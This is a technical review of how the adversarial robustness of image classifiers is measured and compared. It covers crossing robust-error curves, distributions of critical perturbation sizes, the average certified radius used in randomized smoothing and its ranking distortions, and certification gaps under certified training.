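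They then compared small convolutional networks with the same architecture but different training methods. One network had standard training and another had adversarial training. A third method, KW, named after Wong and Kolter, trains on a provable bound on the loss. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty for decision boundaries that pass close to the training points, and MMR-UNIV applies such a penalty in two norms at once. The table gives the robust error on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that the network misclassified either before any attack or under an ℓ∞ attack of the given size.

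| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 but the second-highest at 8/255. KW is third at 1/255 and first at the two larger sizes. All three sizes are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a paper reporting any one of them would have looked normal. Standard training is worst and KW beats MMR-UNIV at all three sizes, so those comparisons don't depend on which size is chosen.

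These curves come from attacks, so they show attacked accuracy (one minus the error in the table), not certified accuracy. The result at 8/255 proves that the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy there is at most 8%. It doesn't prove that KW's is higher, because KW's 27% accuracy under attack is also only an upper bound. A certified accuracy above 8% for KW at that radius would prove that it is.

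Imperfect attacks are not the reason that curves can cross, however. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every size in one set and the other has the lower robust error at every size in the other set. Their construction places the data on a number line, where all distances are exact. A small version of it uses seven points:

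- Two points at −7.5 and two at −5.5 belong to class 0.
- One point at 4.5 and two at 6.5 belong to class 1.
- Classifier L puts its boundary at −4, and classifier R puts its boundary at 4. Both label everything to the right of the boundary as class 1, so both classify all seven points correctly.

Only the class 0 points are close to L's boundary, at distances 1.5 and 3.5, and only the class 1 points are close to R's, at distances 0.5 and 2.5. Moving the points of one class therefore changes only one classifier's curve at these radii, so we can make the lead alternate as often as we like.

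| Perturbation size | Points on which L is robust | Points on which R is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

A complete verifier would produce exactly these curves. Tighter certification can therefore remove a crossing caused by loose bounds, but not one caused by the classifiers themselves.

Dominance also holds only for the norm in which it is measured. For a linear classifier, Risse and colleagues show that changing the norm stretches or shrinks the curve by a factor that depends on the weights, without altering its shape. With weights (3, 4), a score of 7 gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.4 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1. With weights (5, 0), the same score gives a radius of 1.4 in both norms. The curves of two linear classifiers can therefore cross in one norm but not in another, and Risse and colleagues construct a pair whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

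A curve can also show that a model is tuned to one perturbation size. The MMR + AT networks for two simpler image datasets were trained for an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, and their curves changed slope at about that size. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary to a distance just beyond 0.1 from many images. A score at 0.1 alone would not show this, but an attacker who could use slightly larger perturbations would benefit from it.

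### Distributions of critical ε

With a complete verifier, the same kind of curve can come close to the true robust radii. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied the critical ε of an input, the largest perturbation size at which the network provably keeps the correct label. In theory this is the robust radius, but they searched a grid of 200 ℓ∞ sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 and recorded the largest size that the verifier proved safe, which is a certified radius. If the verifier finds a counterexample at the next size on the grid, the certification gap is at most 0.002.

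The main experiment covered 12 fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It tested each network on the images it classified correctly from a set of 100 training and 100 test images, which gave 2,301 combinations of network and image. Each check could run for up to an hour. A variant of binary search ran two checks at once and cancelled one if the other made it redundant. Timeouts or other failures widened the gap between the proof and the counterexample in only 61 cases. The whole experiment took about 8,100 processor hours, or around three and a half per combination.

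On the training images, the network relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at every perturbation size, but its curve crossed that of a third network, net. At a size of 0.012, the verifier proved robustness for 100% of net's correctly classified images and 93% of relu_4_1024's. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. Counting misclassified images as failures lowers relu_4_1024 to about 86% and 61% and barely changes net, so the curves still cross.

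Leaving out misclassified images matters more for another pair of networks. Bosman and colleagues retrained relu_4_1024 with two kinds of adversarial training, one using a one-step attack (FGSM) and the other a multi-step attack (PGD). The FGSM network classified all 100 test images correctly, and the PGD network classified 77 correctly. Both networks have an average critical ε of 0.223 if errors count as zero. Leaving the errors out raises the PGD network's average to 0.290, which makes it seem more robust than the FGSM network.

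#### The shape of the distributions

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If the fit were exact, the centre and spread of the logarithms would determine a network's whole curve, and a small sample would be enough to estimate both. The curves of two networks would also usually cross, because two log-normal curves with different spreads cross exactly once, though sometimes at a radius where both are close to 0% or 100%.

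The evidence for an exact log-normal fit is weak. With about 100 images per network, the test can detect only fairly large departures. When Bosman and colleagues repeated it for five networks with 400 images each, it rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test's behaviour on large samples of rounded values, and their plots show similar curves for both sample sizes, so the fit may well be a good approximation. However, the fit also failed for most of the adversarially trained networks, which someone choosing a robust model is most likely to consider.

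They found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and concluded that measuring critical ε on training images is sufficient. However, average critical ε was lower on the test images in ten networks, the same to three decimal places in two, and higher in none. Since all the networks used the same 200 images, the test images may have been harder, but a small real difference is also possible.

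An image that is easy to attack in one network tends, moderately, to be easy to attack in another. The rank correlation of critical ε between two networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means both networks put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For net and relu_4_1024 it was only 0.18 and 0.13. A dominant model can therefore be the weaker one on many individual images. It may also be weaker on a whole class, since Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions of critical ε for MNIST networks usually differ significantly between classes. If particular inputs matter, such as stop signs, it helps to draw a separate curve for them.

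#### Larger images

The method failed on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a one-hour limit for each check, and concluded that they could make no general statements from the resulting distributions. On the CIFAR-10 networks, between 19% and 62% of the test images produced no result at any perturbation size. On GTSRB, nearly every image produced some result, but timeouts often left a wide interval between the largest size proved safe and the smallest with a counterexample. For one adversarially trained network, this interval averaged 0.048, or about 12/255, which is larger than the usual test size of 8/255.

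Training meant to improve robustness makes the checks harder to complete. For the MNIST network nn, adversarial training multiplied the number of timeouts by 69 with FGSM and by 59 with PGD. When many checks time out, a model's true curve is known only to lie in a band between a lower curve from proofs and an upper curve from counterexamples. If two models' bands overlap, their true order is unknown, even if one has the higher certified curve at every radius. The bands of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition overlapped in this way, so their order is unknown.

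### Inputs near a class boundary

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* that some inputs are naturally close to another class, so even a perfect classifier would have small radii there. Every model therefore looks fragile on a test set with many such inputs and robust on one with few. Giraudon and colleagues split 100 images into an easier and a harder half according to the model's loss. The average radius in the easier half was about 2.2 times that in the harder half for a digit network, and about 2.6 times for a CIFAR-10 network.

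The proposed remedy is to divide each radius by a measure of how easy the input is for the model. If the model gives the true label probability p, the divisor is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the score is the average of these ratios. For a two-class logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the log-odds equal the linear score, so the ratio is the same at every correctly classified input. With the linear score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the point (1, 1) has log-odds of 7 and an ℓ2 radius of 1.4, so the ratio is 0.2. At (2, 2), the log-odds and the radius both double, so the ratio is still 0.2.

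On the two neural networks, the adjusted score differed between the easier and harder halves by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3. Like the average radius, it rated an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network above an ordinary one. But Giraudon and colleagues did not certify the radii in these experiments. They looked for label changes in at most 5,000 random directions at each distance, a search that can easily miss the most damaging direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

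A more basic problem is that the adjusted score depends on the model's confidence as well as its decisions. Multiplying all the weights of the linear classifier by ten gives 30x₁ + 40x₂, which labels every point as before and has the same radii. But the log-odds at (1, 1) rise to 70, and the adjusted score falls from 0.2 to 0.02. An overconfident model would thus score lower than one that makes the same decisions with less confidence. The adjustment makes one model's score less sensitive to the choice of test inputs, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between two models whose confidence differs.

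The objection is correct about what a single radius means. Wang and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. It has a robust radius of r at an input only if the same label remains more probable everywhere within distance r. But comparing two models on the same inputs tests both on the same hard cases, and an attacker can exploit those cases whatever makes them hard. A test set with the same mix of easy and hard inputs as the intended use deals with the sampling problem without the need to consider confidence.

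How close the classes are to each other also explains little at the perturbation sizes that researchers usually test. Risse and colleagues took samples of 10,000 images from each dataset and measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 (about 69/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 (about 18/255) for the traffic signs. Regions of radius 8/255 around two images don't overlap if the images are more than 16/255 apart. Some classifier could therefore have a robust radius of 8/255 at all of these images, though the traffic signs exceed the required distance by only about 2/255. Larger samples would contain closer pairs.

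### Changes in the output probabilities

A radius also ignores how far the model's probabilities move before the label changes. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) gives an example with two models on a two-class problem, each perturbed by the same amount. The probability of the original label drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first model and from 0.55 to 0.45 in the second. The first model is more robust by radius because its label doesn't change, even though its probability moved by 0.3 and the second model's by only 0.1. Kent adds that the first model's high starting probability may come from overfitting, in which case its large radius would be misleading.

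As an alternative, Kent proposes the susceptibility ratio, the size of the output change divided by the size of the perturbation, averaged over many inputs and attacks. In a set of networks that classify food photographs, those with higher ratios tended to be less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.911 at one attack size. Dividing the output's distance from the decision boundary by this ratio gives a quick estimate of the radius, even for very large models. The estimate resembles a Lipschitz certificate but uses the average rate of change instead of the maximum, so Kent warns that it substantially overestimates the certified radius.

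A classifier's radius is meant to measure its decisions. If the attacker wants a wrong label, the attack succeeded on the hesitant model and failed on the confident one. The susceptibility ratio also has the same weakness as the difficulty-adjusted score, since halving all of a network's outputs halves the ratio without changing any label or radius. Overfitting does not invalidate a certified radius at a correctly classified test input, because the radius is a proven fact about the model's decisions around that input, whatever produced the confidence. If overfitting causes errors on other test inputs, those inputs count as failures at every radius and lower the whole curve.

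Kent's objection has more force when people use the probabilities themselves. A doctor who reads a predicted risk of 0.6 instead of 0.9 may choose a different treatment even though the predicted label is the same. A certificate for that use would have to bound how much the probability can change, which a curve of label-based radii does not do.

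## Average certified radius and the rankings it distorts

When two certified accuracy curves cross, researchers often rank the models by a single number instead. In work on randomized smoothing, that number has usually been the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. For n test inputs,

ACR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n, where Rᵢ = 0 if the model misclassifies input i or abstains on it.

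Model A above has radii of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so its ACR is 2.1/5 = 0.42. Models B and C both have an ACR of 0.30.

ACR is also the area under the certified accuracy curve. With five test inputs, an input with a radius of 0.5 raises the curve by one fifth at every radius from 0 to 0.5, so it adds 0.5/5 = 0.1 to both the area and the mean radius. For model A, the area is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.42.

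A percentage point of certified accuracy therefore counts equally at every radius, whether or not an attacker could make perturbations of that size. Models B and C have the same ACR, although C certifies all five inputs at radius 0.3 and B certifies only three. Model A has the highest ACR, but C is the best choice against an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.3.

### How ACR became the usual score

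Once randomized smoothing has produced the certified radii, averaging them takes no extra work, and the average certified radius (ACR) lets people compare models without choosing a particular radius. The practice began in 2020, when Zhai and colleagues introduced the training method MACER and cited its larger ACR as evidence that it worked. MACER adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty shrinks as an input's certified radius grows and disappears once the radius passes a target. It applies only to inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, which are also the only inputs that contribute to ACR.

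Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They found 13 that proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Ten of the 13 customised the base classifier and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven based that claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR for randomized smoothing.

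### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

Their first argument is a theorem. Given enough noisy copies, a classifier that ignores its input can have an ACR above any chosen number M. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always outputs the most common label in the test set. It is correct on at least 1/K of the inputs, because the K classes cannot all have a share below 1/K. On those inputs, all N noisy copies receive the correct label, so the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/N) and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). Therefore

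ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, which proves the theorem. To find the required budget, set the right-hand side above M. This means that α^(1/N) must exceed Φ(MK/σ), or, in logarithms, that (log α)/N must exceed log Φ(MK/σ). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by log Φ(MK/σ) reverses the inequality:

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

The paper's appendix inverts this fraction. For two classes with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and M = 0.9, the correct formula requires at least 189 copies. The inverted one gives 2, which is too few to certify anything. The error does not affect the theorem.

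On realistic problems, the required sampling budget is unattainable. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so with σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000 a constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.19. Matching the 0.562 of a network with ordinary noise training would take about 5 × 10²⁹ noisy copies per image. The theorem matters because it shows that one input can contribute an unlimited amount to the mean, so success on a single class can outweigh failure on all the others. Tighter certification would not fix this, since the constant classifier's true robust radius on that class is infinite.

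### Rankings that change with the certification budget

With a small budget, which of two models ranks higher can depend on N. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other gives the correct label probability p_A = 0.9 on every input. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last follows from the same formulas.

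| Noisy copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier leads at 50 copies, falls behind at 100 and leads again at 200. At first, extra copies help the other classifier more, because they quickly reduce the uncertainty about a 90% vote. But its radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps growing. Sun and colleagues report that the constant classifier stays ahead at every larger budget. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 ranks the two more sensibly at every budget in the table, giving 100% to the classifier that is always right and 50% to the constant one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 200 copies, so budgets this small do occur in practice.

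A formula in Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, suggests that the budget usually matters less for rankings. They assume that p_A is mostly above 0.7 but never reaches 1. The ACR from n copies is then roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n

times the ACR from unlimited copies, where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. This factor is 0.83 for 1,000 copies, 0.95 for 10,000 and 0.98 for 100,000. It is the same for every model, so if the formula were exact, changing the budget would rescale all the scores equally and leave their order alone.

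Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They added noise to the image and had a second language model judge each answer as harmful or harmless, which turns the task into classification with two labels. With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies, close to the 55% the formula predicts.

However, the assumption about p_A excludes the inputs that distort the rankings, which are those whose noise samples all get the same label. When N rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the formula predicts a 4% increase in ACR, but the radius of these inputs rises by 19%, so a larger N still favours models with many of them.

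### Why near-unanimous inputs dominate the average

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises slowly when p_A is just above one half and very steeply when it is close to 1. Its slope is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Far from the centre of the bell curve, φ is tiny and the slope is huge. For σ = 1:

| p_A | Radius | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
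| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |

Sun and colleagues use p_A for the probability of the correct label, and they call inputs with a p_A below one half hard and those above it easy. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds 0.76 to its radius. An input with no certified radius would have to reach a p_A of about 0.78 to add as much. Improvements that stay below one half don't change ACR, so it remains the same if training raises an input's p_A from 0.1 to 0.45. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of the images were still hard at the end of training.

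Even where the slope is steep, further improvement on easy inputs can be difficult. To raise its accuracy on noisy copies of an input from 0.99 to 0.999, a network has to eliminate nine tenths of its remaining errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and treat the idea that a network can raise its ACR by concentrating on easy inputs as a hypothesis to test.

### Raising ACR by neglecting hard images

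They tested it by modifying Gaussian training, the basic method of adding noise to the training images, in three ways:

- Partway through training, they dropped the images with the lowest p_A. At σ = 0.5, this removed 20% of the training set, and at σ = 1.0 it removed 42%.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their approximate certified radius was larger.
- They used an attack to turn each random noise vector towards one of the same length that causes an error. On easy images, random noise alone seldom finds such errors.

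The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with N = 100,000. CAT-RS, which previously had the highest ACR, applies different training losses to easy and hard inputs.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

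The modified training has the highest ACR but certifies fewer images than Gaussian training at radii 0 and 0.25. The two curves cross at a radius of about 0.35. The area between them subtracts only about 0.02 from the modified training's ACR below the crossing and adds about 0.21 above it. The modified training therefore leads by a wide margin on ACR, even though Gaussian training gives the better guarantee against an attacker limited to 0.25.

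The lead over CAT-RS is less secure. Over three runs with different random seeds, the modified training averaged 0.759 at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.001. At σ = 0.25 it averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS's 0.562. The lead is clear only at σ = 1.0, at 0.843 against 0.815. But a rough tie is enough to show that a method designed to neglect hard images can match years of progress in ACR. On ImageNet, a simplified version achieved between 85% and 97% of the best existing method's improvement over Gaussian training.

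Existing methods show the same pattern. At all three noise levels, each of the five that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a higher ACR than Gaussian training and a lower accuracy at radius 0. They also measured the average length of the training gradient for easy and hard images, which indicates how strongly each group influences the network's weights. At σ = 0.5, the average for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones with Gaussian training and 4.28 times with CAT-RS. This ratio doesn't fully explain ACR, though. The SmoothAdv method has a higher ratio than the Consistency method (1.00 against 0.78) but a lower ACR (0.68 against 0.72).

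Neglecting hard images doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much either. At σ = 0.25, dropping them without making the other two changes raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515. Accuracy at radius 0 barely moved, from 81.3% to 81.2%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 66.7% to 69.3%. Attack-guided noise alone reduced accuracy at radius 0 further, to 76.7%. A higher ACR can therefore come with almost no loss on hard images or with a substantial one, and readers can't tell which from the score.

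An average can also hide large differences between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports almost the same mean radius for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 (0.51 and 0.50), but accuracy on the worst class was 42.4% for the first and 20.8% for the second. The paper also reports the mean radius over correctly classified images only, which rose steadily with the noise level and reached 1.80 at σ = 3.0, where accuracy on the worst class was 1.2%. ACR counts errors as zero, which lowers the mean at that noise level to 0.32, so it at least avoids this worse distortion.

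### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. One is to estimate p_A for every test input with a large budget, such as 100,000 copies, and report the share of inputs whose p_A exceeds each value between 0.5 and 1. A model with a larger share than another at every value is better for any certification budget.

Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a different number of copies per input without running the model again. Suppose that σ = 1, α = 0.01, and a small device can run only 100 copies per input. To certify a radius of 0.5, an input needs a p_A of about 0.81. In the model with the modified training, 31.6% of the test images reach that value, so its certified accuracy at 0.5 would be roughly that figure. They can also recover the distribution of p_A from a published certified accuracy curve if it was computed with a large number of copies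 per input.

For a fixed σ, the distribution therefore contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve but does not depend on the budget. It works well for the constant classifier. In the two-class example, that classifier's share is 50% at every value of p_A, however many copies are available, while the other classifier's share is 100% up to p_A = 0.9.

The distribution of p_A often doesn't show which method is best. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training was best for p_A from 0.5 to about 0.65 at every noise level, and other methods were best at higher values. Only a few pairs of methods had a clear order, such as CAT-RS over SmoothMix at σ = 0.5. The distribution also can't be used to compare models with different noise levels directly, because the same p_A gives a different radius at each level. A p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0.

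### Choosing the best noise level at each radius

The other proposal deals with different noise levels. For each training method, it takes the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieves at a given radius, with N and α fixed. This suits a developer who knows which radius matters and can choose σ to fit it. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, it gives:

| Radius | Gaussian training | Sun and colleagues |
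|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 20.6% |

The training method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit ACR now beats Gaussian training at every radius they report except 0. A developer interested in radius 0.25 would use σ = 0.25, where both methods do better than at σ = 0.5 and Sun and colleagues' method leads. Gaussian training had the higher certified accuracy at that radius when σ was fixed at 0.5, so part of the apparent harm to hard images came from comparing models at a noise level that doesn't suit small radii. Sun and colleagues' method also matches or beats CAT-RS at every reported radius, so on these data ACR and its proposed replacement give mostly the same ranking of training methods.

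The resulting curve describes a training method, and no single model has to achieve it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* shows how large the difference can be. In this system, one smoothed network chooses a noise level for each input, and a second network classifies the input with that noise. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of noise stays the same and the radius within which the label does. The table compares the fine-tuned system with the best of three models that each use one fixed noise level.

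| Radius | Best of three separate models | Single system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.2% | 34.2% |
| 2.0 | 4.9% | 6.7% |

The single system does much worse at small radii, although it does better at a radius of 2.0. Someone deploying one model for attacks of many sizes should compare the curves of complete systems.

### When an average is the right score

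ACR does measure something useful. At σ = 0.5, the method with the higher ACR certifies 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, while Gaussian training certifies 23.7%. These guarantees are proven, and Sun and colleagues accept that training methods have made real progress.

A mean is also the correct summary for someone who values every unit of radius equally. Suppose an attack is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 2. If no certified radius exceeds 2, the chance that a random test input is correctly classified and certified against the attack is ACR/2. For the two models at σ = 0.5, that chance is 38% with the modified training and 28% with Gaussian training, so the model with the higher ACR is the better choice.

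If attacks are never larger than 0.5, a radius of 1.9 protects no better than one of 0.5, so the average should count every radius above 0.5 as 0.5. This gives about 0.27 for the modified training and 0.29 for Gaussian training, which reverses their ranking. With a limit of 1.0, the modified training leads again, at about 0.49 against 0.46. A limit also prevents a constant classifier from getting an arbitrarily high score, since no input can contribute more than the limit. But the user has to decide how large an attack is plausible, a decision that ACR seemed to make unnecessary.

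### Scores in papers from 2026

Several papers from 2026 compare smoothed models by certified accuracy at chosen radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses this measure together with certification time. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the functions on their connections as well as the connection strengths, also counts the inputs certified at a threshold radius. Jung and Szyller use a radius of 0.25. These examples do not show that ACR has disappeared. They also do not show that criticism of ACR caused the change, since Cohen and colleagues already reported certified accuracy at separate radii in 2019.

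The area under the curve is also still used to choose a noise level, as in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*. That paper uses ACR to mean "absolute certified accuracy", the height of the curve at one radius, rather than average certified radius.

Certified accuracy at one radius has the opposite weakness to an average, because it depends only on whether each image passes a threshold. Jung and Szyller use σ = 0.25, so an image counts at radius 0.25 if the lower bound on its p_A is at least Φ(1), or about 0.84. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 doesn't change the score, and an image with a bound of 0.83 counts the same as a misclassified one.

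## When a larger certified radius shows a more robust model

A certified accuracy curve or an average certified radius can show which model has the stronger proven guarantee. Concluding that the same model is harder to attack takes a further step, from "A has larger certified radii than B" to "A is more robust than B". That step is valid if three premises hold:

1. Both sets of certificates are sound.
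2. They concern the same perturbations and the same test inputs.
3. B's certification gap does not exceed A's by as much as A leads in certified radius.

Readers can usually check the first two premises, which the next section covers, from a description of the tests. The third is harder to check because the gap depends on the true robust radius, which nobody knows for a large network.

At a single input, the robust radius R is the certified radius c plus the gap g, so

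R_A − R_B = (c_A − c_B) − (g_B − g_A).

Suppose model A has a certified radius of 0.7 and model B has one of 0.5. If the gap between certified and robust radius is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, their robust radii are 0.8 and 0.7, so A is more robust. If B's gap is 0.4 instead, its robust radius is 0.9, and the certified radii rank the models wrongly. The ranking is correct as long as B's gap exceeds A's by less than 0.2, the difference between their certified radii, so large gaps do no harm if they are about equal. The same comparison applies to certified accuracies at a fixed radius, where the gap is the share of test inputs on which a model is robust but not certified to be.

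### A condition that settles the comparison

An attack limits how large B's gap can be. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's attacked accuracy at the same radius, then on that test set

robust accuracy of A ≥ certified accuracy of A > attacked accuracy of B ≥ robust accuracy of B.

If classifier A's certified accuracy at a given radius is higher than classifier B's accuracy under attack at that radius, A is certainly more robust there, however far either figure is from the true robust accuracy. This comparison requires neither an attack on A nor a certificate for B. B's ordinary accuracy can also replace its accuracy under attack, because robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy.

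Take three invented networks, tested on the same inputs at the same radius:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 62% |
| B | 40% | 68% |
| C | 45% | 52% |

A is more robust than C, because A's robust accuracy is at least 55% and C's is at most 52%. A also leads B by 15 points in certified accuracy, but either could be more robust. Depending on the inputs without a verdict, A's robust accuracy is between 55% and 62%, and B's is between 40% and 68%. The comparison between B and C is also undecided, although C has the higher certified accuracy.

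Further testing can show which model is more robust only if it changes B's figures. A's certified accuracy cannot rise above 62%, so proving that A is more robust requires an attack that lowers B's accuracy below 62%. Proving that B is more robust requires a verifier that certifies B on more than 55% of the inputs, because no attack can lower A's accuracy below 55%. Extra computing time is therefore better used on B first.

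A is the best choice for the strongest proven guarantee. Someone who wants the network that is hardest to attack can rule out C but cannot yet choose between A and B.

### Why certification gaps differ

#### Certified training

Certified training makes a network both more robust and easier to bound, and the two effects are hard to separate. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses tightness to measure how easy a network is to bound. Tightness is the width of the network's exact output range under a very small perturbation, divided by the width that interval bound propagation computes, so a tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact.

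The small ReLU network used earlier, with a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and margin m = a₁ − a₂ + 1, has a tightness of 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0). Both units are positive there, so x₁ cancels and m equals 2x₂ + 1. A perturbation of size ε can change m by at most 2ε. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation and allows a change of 4ε, so it certifies only half of the robust radius.

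Training on interval bounds penalises this excess width, which pushes the network towards weights whose effects do not cancel. That is a severe restriction. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, where each of the 100 input–output pairs has a positive or negative overall effect, Mao and colleagues find that exact bounds leave only 19 of the 100 signs free to choose. The network loses accuracy as a result. They compared training methods on one small CIFAR-10 architecture at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, taking the results for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers:

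| Training | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

The last four rows are certified training methods, ordered by how much they rely on interval bounds. COLT uses none, and IBP trains on the interval bounds for the whole permitted region.

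Where a network is nearly linear around an input, interval bounds certify a radius roughly equal to the robust radius multiplied by the tightness. The IBP network could therefore get the larger certified radius from interval bounds even if the PGD network's robust radius were hundreds of times as large. Ranking networks by interval bounds alone would mostly sort them by tightness.

More precise verifiers remove much of this advantage. The certified accuracies in the table come from such verifiers, and the network that is easiest to bound has the lowest certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024), a broader benchmark of certified training methods, found the same pattern at small perturbation sizes. Certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best models had a tightness close to zero. At large perturbation sizes, the relationship was unclear.

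The choice of verifier matters much less for a network trained on interval bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), simple interval bounds on such networks verified a large proportion of the images that a method requiring far more computation could verify. Replacing a loose verifier with a precise one therefore raises some models' scores far more than others'.

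#### Time limits

A complete verifier with unlimited time would have no gap. With a deadline, the gap depends on how quickly the verifier can settle each input, which also varies with training. GPUPoly, which Müller and colleagues built to compute linear bounds on graphics processors, is incomplete, but its running times illustrate this variation. The median time per image was 397 seconds for an 18-layer network with PGD training and 16.9 milliseconds for one with certified training, even though the perturbation size was about 16 times as large for the second network. A limit of one minute per image would have left more than half of the first network's images without a result.

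#### Smoothing and the shape of the decision region

Apart from sampling error, the radius certified by randomized smoothing equals the smoothed classifier's true robustness radius when the base classifier is linear, which is the worst case for a given p_A. For other base classifiers, the true radius can be substantially larger than the certified one.

Suppose that σ = 1 and that two base classifiers choose between labels A and B. The first is linear and has p_A = 0.9. The second gives label A inside a strip centred on the input and label B outside it, with p_A = 0.88. Their certified radii are Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.88) ≈ 1.17. The second classifier's errors are split evenly between the two sides of the strip, so a perturbation towards one edge moves the noisy copies away from the other. Its smoothed version keeps label A up to a distance of about 1.55, so it has a larger robust radius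 than the first despite its smaller certified radius.

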